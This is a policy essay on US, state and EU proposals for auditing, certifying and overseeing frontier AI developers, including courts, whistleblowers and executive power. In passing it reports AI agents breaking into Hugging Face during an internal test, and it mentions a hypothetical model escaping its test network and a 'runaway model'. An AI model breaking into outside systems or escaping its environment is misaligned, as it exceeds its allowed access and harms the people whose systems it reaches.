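The June draft was 269 pages long and covered subjects as varied as school lessons and data-centre cooling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the draft itself. Under the draft, a single IVO would have checked both whether a developer followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act divides this work between an auditor and an IVO, which makes them more likely to catch a mistake but means each sees less of the company.

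The draft would also have written CAISI into law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and had it analyse the IVOs' reports. The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary instead and does not mention CAISI. The government's experienced testers would therefore be guaranteed a part in an emergency finding only if the Under Secretary or the Secretary asked them.

The later version of the bill dropped the earlier one's protection for whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that insiders would have no way to report a violation of the bill. Anyone, including an employee, could confidentially report a "critical safety incident", such as stolen model weights or loss of control. But a company can break its framework without causing an incident, and the bill would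 not protect an employee from being fired for speaking up. This affects the evidence because auditors learn a good deal from staff. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been in committee since May 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to join the Energy Department's testing programme before releasing an advanced system, and to hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. Developers that did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Unlike a licensing law, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model even if it failed every test.

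Hawley's bill postpones the question of certification by giving the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on what the testers had learned. This order makes good sense because officials would collect data before deciding what to certify. Government testers would also have far better access than CAISI gets through voluntary agreements. But they would have little ability to make their findings heard, because the tests could be classified and the formal report would go to the developer.

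The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and be able to shut their systems down. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the deciding department to consult intelligence officials, who may know whether a strange attack came from a foreign spy or a runaway model. Defying an emergency order could cost an operator $20 million a day.

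Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill also wouldn't cover Larkfield's stray name lookups, which happened during tests too.

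Another AI safety bill, from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, reached the Senate floor, where a Republican objection blocked it at the end of September. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills passed. The same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

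### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of them by early December, and any that it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

| Bill | Last known position |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Great American AI Act | A draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025; no sign of passage |
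| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants a vote before January |
| Warner's AI safety bill | Blocked in the Senate |

Two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Trahan may now advance a new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. She would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She published an outline on 19 November but not the full text, so it is unclear whether the Secretary would have to answer an IVO.

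In September, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on "their AI bill" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This may have been the Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley later announced a different bill that would make companies liable for harm done by recklessly designed AI agents.

A Democratic majority is more likely to produce hearings than laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects opportunities for bipartisan bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and could veto any bill Congress sends him.

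### What the states add

State laws already exist, and they rely mostly on the developer's own statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and adds a state office that large developers must register with. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

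Under these laws, officials get involved when they suspect a violation, and they must then make their case to a judge. The laws don't require them to certify that a developer is safe or has kept its commitments. Going to court is harder than signing a certificate, and it puts the evidence before someone with no stake in the outcome. If nobody sues a company, that doesn't mean officials have approved it.

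Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern certifiers and auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would have listed them and taken complaints about them. California has since enacted a process for validating AI auditors.

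The protection from lawsuits would have given a private certificate much the same legal effect as an official determination. It would also have made the choice of certifier worth a great deal of money to the developer, who would have been tempted to find a lenient one.

### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission decides what to do about a dangerous general-purpose model, and its AI Office evaluates the model. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model.

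The panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which carries extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. An alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

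The Act provides that the Commission "may" use its powers to assess an alert, after informing a board of representatives from the member states, but doesn't require it to. The Commission can demand documents from the company, have the AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the panel. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act itself doesn't require the Commission to give the panel written reasons for not acting on an alert, so an alert has roughly the same standing as an IVO's referral in the American bill.

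The panel's members must be independent of AI companies, and no company pays them, but the Commission selects them. Although an IVO would work for the company it assessed, it would have better evidence than the panel. The panel's members have no right of their own to enter a company or read its logs, and they have to persuade the Commission to request any information they need from a developer.

The Commission has one power that comes close to executive certification. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lutnick's letter of 30 June 2026 also ended a restriction in return for promises, but Anthropic published its own list of those promises, which was longer than the letter's. A binding commitment would at least give both sides a single text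 to refer to in a dispute.

The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert by December 2026. This is weak evidence about the models, because the Commission only gained its powers to enforce these rules in August, and the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert.

### Are the audits too burdensome?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer complaints about red tape by pointing to the bill's thresholds. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that tying the rules to substantial AI spending leaves smaller companies free to build. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill targets a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

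Audit fees would be small compared with what the covered developers spend on AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million or more. The smallest developer that needed annual audits would have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so three audits at $1 million each would add about 0.3%. The larger burdens are probably the time engineers spend answering questions and the risk that a secret leaks. The bill lets companies limit that risk by requiring auditors to read documents on site without copying them.

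A better objection is that Congress would be asking auditors to certify results before anyone had agreed on the method. The bill tells auditors to use "generally accepted" approaches, which hardly exist yet for frontier models, though the Under Secretary's rules could supply some of them. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that lawmakers should first define what auditors would measure, perhaps using international standards bodies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

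### Do developers still set their own standard?

Developers largely set the limits they are audited against, at least below the top tier. Suppose Larkfield's new model scores 66 on a hacking test for which its framework sets a limit of 60. Larkfield could raise the limit to 70, release the model, and publish a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then check the model against 70 and could honestly certify that Larkfield had complied.

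An IVO could object if Larkfield were in the top tier. Other developers, including one with $4 billion in revenue, would face only the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set for frameworks, however dangerous their models. These requirements might amount to little. They must address a list of topics in the bill, such as how a company identifies its risk thresholds, but the list sets no thresholds.

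In September, when executives were offering to help with regulation, Hawley said, "No to them writing the regulations," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He was not talking about this bill. Companies know their models best, and an official limit might be out of date within months. That is a decent reason to let developers propose limits, as long as someone else approves any change that loosens them.

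### What happens to state law?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The clause appears to cover existing laws too. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what it is aimed at. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws.

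Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, attacked the bill for freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers who had signed a letter against the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

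The sponsors reply that fifty sets of rules would be worse than one. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards. The trade group CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while this clause would override only a few kinds of rules for developers.

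The bill's timing is harder for the sponsors to defend. The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, a company might not be required to have a safety framework under either California or federal law. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but said it wants state laws kept until their replacements are ready.

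Trahan's November outline goes much further to meet the critics. It would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and keeping more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than California's 15 days, but a state might count events that the federal definition leaves out. Unless Congress names an official to make that comparison, the courts would probably decide, and until they did, companies would face the same uncertainty that the sponsors set out to remove.

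## Who can correct a wrong certification?

Courts can set aside an official's determination about a developer, but only if someone with a right to sue challenges it. Even then, a judge seldom decides whether the official was correct. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the judge reviews whether the agency obeyed the law and reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had, so a court can uphold a determination that is mistaken about a model.

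The agency must produce its administrative record, the material that the official had when deciding. Its lawyers can't defend the decision with a reason they thought of later. If a department banned a model made by Larkfield, the invented developer, on the ground that the model had escaped its test network, the record would have to include the evaluators' report that 370 logged runs showed no outside connection.

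In 2019, the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to protect minority voters. The Census Bureau's experts had advised against the question, but the Court held that Ross could overrule them because he had to weigh uncertain risks against each other. However, five justices rejected his explanation as contrived, because documents in the record showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it.

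Much executive certification escapes this kind of review. The Act covers agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not one, so nobody could have used the Act to challenge Reagan's certifications on Pakistan. The export law behind the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models exempts most decisions made under it from such review. Judges also defer more to officials on national security, because judges often see only part of the intelligence, can't easily test a prediction about an enemy, and could get people killed with a mistaken ruling. These are good reasons to accept an official's estimate of a danger, but weaker reasons to assume that a proper estimate was made.

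### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

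Hegseth announced his own ban the same day and made it formal on 3 March under two procurement laws, one of them the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found under that Act that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was "necessary to protect national security", and that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available. He also found an urgent need to act. The Act normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to reply first, but a finding of urgency lets an official postpone both.

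The government's analysis in the California case was four pages long. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic's chief executive, wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. (He is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force.) Lin called the record "slim" and noted that these four pages contained the government's entire rationale. Much of it depended on the claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

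Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. On 27 August Lin agreed. She pointed out that days before the ban Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and that after the ban the Pentagon kept negotiating with it and wrote "we are very close here". She also ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting and that Hegseth had misapplied the law. The Pentagon had no record of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, and its security agency had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

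The government's best argument is that an army relying on a supplier's model needs to know that the model will work during an operation. Commercial Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, before Anthropic fixed the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it hardly explains why defence contractors had to stop doing business with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

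The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the outcome depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",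 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News story.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
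| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |
| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated | Claim rejected |
| Latest known position | Set aside, with a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The courts could reach opposite results on the designations from much the same facts because the two laws are worded differently. Their decisions are harder to reconcile on free speech, since both courts were considering why the government had turned against Anthropic that winter.

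Katsas's reading of the language is plausible, but under it the finding barely distinguishes Anthropic from other leading developers, which also train their models to refuse some requests and so "manipulate" them in the same sense. The Pentagon's real complaint was about the contract. If an official can honestly make the required finding about almost any supplier, the official can choose one for reasons left out of the finding.

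Judicial review was also slow. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the Pentagon's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

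An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could raise the same problem. The bill would let a developer challenge a final order in court, but a court working at that pace might not reach the merits before the order expired after 90 days.

### Who can sue over a favourable certificate?

Anthropic could easily show that the designation harmed it. But when an official wrongly certifies that a developer has behaved well, the developer has no reason to sue, and often nobody else has standing to. To have standing in federal court, a person must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the official's act caused and a court could remedy.

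Suppose a department wrongly certifies that Larkfield's models never reach outside systems. A hospital that fears an intrusion probably can't sue, because the Supreme Court held in a 2013 surveillance case that a future injury must be "certainly impending". If the model gets into the hospital's network, the hospital has an injury but must still show that Larkfield would have stopped the model if the department had refused to certify. A rival developer that lost a contract to Larkfield might have a better claim, though it would be suing over lost sales rather than safety.

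Courts have sometimes let outsiders challenge a certification decision. In the 1980s, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige declined to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling limits, in return for Japan's promise to end commercial whaling later. Certification would have triggered sanctions, and conservation groups sued. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that the groups had standing, since their members watched and studied whales, but ruled 5–4 that the law let Baldrige make the deal. Standing may be harder to establish for an AI certification, because few people have as clear a connection to a developer's network logs as those members had to whales.

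Victims usually can't recover money from the government for a careless certificate either. In 1973, more than 120 people died after a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707, a type of aircraft that American officials had certified as safe. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in 1984 that the families could not sue the United States for certifying it negligently, because Congress had protected officials' discretion over how thoroughly to check.

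A decision to do nothing is even harder to challenge, since courts presume that officials may choose when to enforce the law. If the Commerce Secretary ignored a reviewer's warning about Larkfield under the FRONTIER Act, nobody would have an order to challenge in court.

### What Congress can find out

Members of Congress don't need standing to ask questions. They can write reporting duties into law, as they did for arms control and nuclear weapons, and their committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. But enforcement is weak, because the Justice Department rarely prosecutes an official who defies a subpoena on the president's instructions, and a lawsuit can outlast that president's time in office. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but didn't question him until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

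The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has a legal right to most agency records, and its staff know how to read them. It could look for disagreements the public never heard about, as it did in its study of the nuclear stockpile reports. For instance, it could compare CAISI's draft findings on a developer with the sentence the Commerce Secretary signed. But such an audit can take a year or more, and the department may decline its recommendations.

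Committees' willingness to do such work depends on which party runs them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and her Democratic colleagues could only write letters about the June decisions on Anthropic's models, but Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and will then decide which subpoenas to issue. Officials may still resist, so committees will probably also ask the AI companies for their copies of communications with the government.

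### The order of 20 November

On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately tell the White House and their contracting agencies about "any pending or future congressional request" concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials have determined are covered by executive privilege, the president's limited right to keep government communications confidential. If a company disobeys, agencies must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

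Executive Order 14438 contains no definitions and no procedure for contesting an instruction, as The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* points out. The White House budget office must write guidance but has no deadline.

The order's stated policy is to save money and protect confidential information by preventing "uncoordinated disclosures", according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). The confidentiality argument has some merit, because privilege belongs to the government, and claiming it is pointless once a contractor has handed over the privileged document. The contractor also has little reason to resist a committee to protect the government's confidential information.

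Jamie Raskin, the leading Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, argues that companies that withhold subpoenaed material without a lawful claim of privilege could face contempt proceedings, while those that answer without telling the White House could lose their government business. IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* reports that she cites a 1957 Supreme Court decision recognising Congress's power to investigate corruption and waste, and a 1996 decision protecting contractors' free speech. No court has yet tested the order. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal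 Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) states that an instruction from the executive branch does not cancel a congressional subpoena.

The privilege argument doesn't justify the order's full reach. A company must report a request even if the request covers nothing privileged, which gives officials early warning of what a committee is looking for. The officials under investigation may also be the ones who decide what is privileged.

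Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts in 2025, so the order probably covers them. If a committee asked OpenAI which official had requested the delay of GPT-5.6, the company would have to tell the White House about the question and might then be instructed to withhold the relevant emails. The withholding rule concerns communications, so it should not cover raw test logs that a company never sent to the government. It would cover a message in which an official asked for softer wording, even though that message might be the best evidence that somebody had altered a finding.

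### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Large departments also have an inspector general, who investigates them from within and reports to both the department's head and Congress. When an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the head has seven days to send the report to Congress and may add comments. Commerce's inspector general could use this process if someone had rewritten a CAISI finding.

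Inspectors general have lost some of their protection. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

Since 2012, federal law has protected government employees who report efforts to distort or suppress research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the result would be illegal, grossly improper or seriously dangerous to the public. The law therefore formally protects CAISI's testers if they report that an official changed their conclusions and reasonably believe the change would have such a result. A tester who suffers retaliation must normally complain to the Office of Special Counsel, and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump dismissed the head of the Office and the chair of the Board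 in 2025.

Employees of a private firm that CAISI hired to help with its tests would have similar protection under federal contractor laws. They may report misconduct to a member of Congress, and the November order doesn't change that, though a manager might think it does. These laws do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

Intelligence employees have a separate route to Congress, through the Director of National Intelligence. If their inspector general finds an urgent complaint credible, the director has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director, Joseph Maguire, at first withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, but the inspector general told the congressional committees that it existed. If an analyst now complained that someone had slanted a finding on the White House Accord, the complaint would go to Jay Clayton, who helps run the working group on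 the accord.

Staff at AI companies depend mainly on state law, since Congress has not passed the federal bill to protect them. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. It therefore might not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believe that the company fired them for communicating with evaluators. An engineer who does not work on safety but discovers a problem may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

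### Signing under penalty

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told its auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate under the Act's criminal provision faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the offence is wilful, the limits rise to 20 years and $5 million.

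Many executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign as well, which links the final signature to the people who know the facts. Convictions are harder to get, and Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the law, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The law concerns reports to investors, so it covers a claim about AI safety only if the claim appears in such a report and is important to investors.

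A Commerce Secretary who certifies a developer faces nothing comparable. A general law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government, including in some dealings with Congress. But prosecutors who work for the president would have to bring the case and prove that the Secretary knew the statement was false. When the statement depends on a word like "possess" or "imminent", the Secretary can probably cite a reading that makes it true. The president has broad immunity for official acts.

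Threatening officials with prison might only lead them to write vaguer certificates, or none. Congress could more usefully copy the list of steps executives must take before signing. A Secretary might have to certify that they had read the evaluators' full report and told the relevant committees about every limitation in it. A reporter could check those statements without first deciding what "imminent" means.

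### Can Congress appoint someone the president can't dismiss?

In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), writing that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law he could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down that limit and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

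Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove the officers who use that power for him. If they use it badly, Roberts wrote, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", whereas voters cannot punish an independent official for a bad decision.

The opposing argument is that officials make some decisions better without that pressure. Slaughter said independence lets officials decide "on the merits, about the facts" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress created to use nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

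Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, doubts that neutral experts ever ran these agencies. The commissioner in the 1935 case, William Humphrey, seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to expertise. Gorsuch adds that even technical experts have to trade off competing values when they make policy. He is surely right, and deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks involves the same kind of tradeoff. His point applies much less to experts who only report how often a jailbreak worked.

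The ruling leaves some room for that distinction. The Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, and an official who can take a model off the market almost certainly exercises it too. But in a passage that five justices joined, Roberts noted that not every office has executive power, and cited an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that only help Congress legislate. An office that tested models and reported its findings to Congress might fall into this category, so Congress might be able to protect the office's head from dismissal. If the office could also compel developers to hand over logs and fine those that refused, it would look much more like the FTC.

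The nuclear laboratories are another model. Their directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, so the president can't simply dismiss them, though the Energy Department has considerable influence over its contractors. The directors' reports need not count as an exercise of executive power, because the president decides what to do about them.

Ordinary testers may have less job security than before. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom department heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling may also affect civil service protections. If later courts read it that broadly, a president could dismiss a CAISI scientist over an unwelcome result, and the scientist would have to rely on whistleblower law.

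Even if Congress can't protect a certifying agency's leaders from dismissal, it can still control how the agency acts. It could require the Senate to confirm the leaders, or set up a commission with members from both parties and require a supermajority to certify, so that the president's party couldn't issue a certificate alone. But the president could dismiss the other party's members, and if the law required a quorum, the commission might be unable to certify or restrict any model until the Senate confirmed replacements.

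The Supreme Court did uphold removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, in a separate case, because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". The justices trace that tradition to the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and a new AI agency would have no such history.
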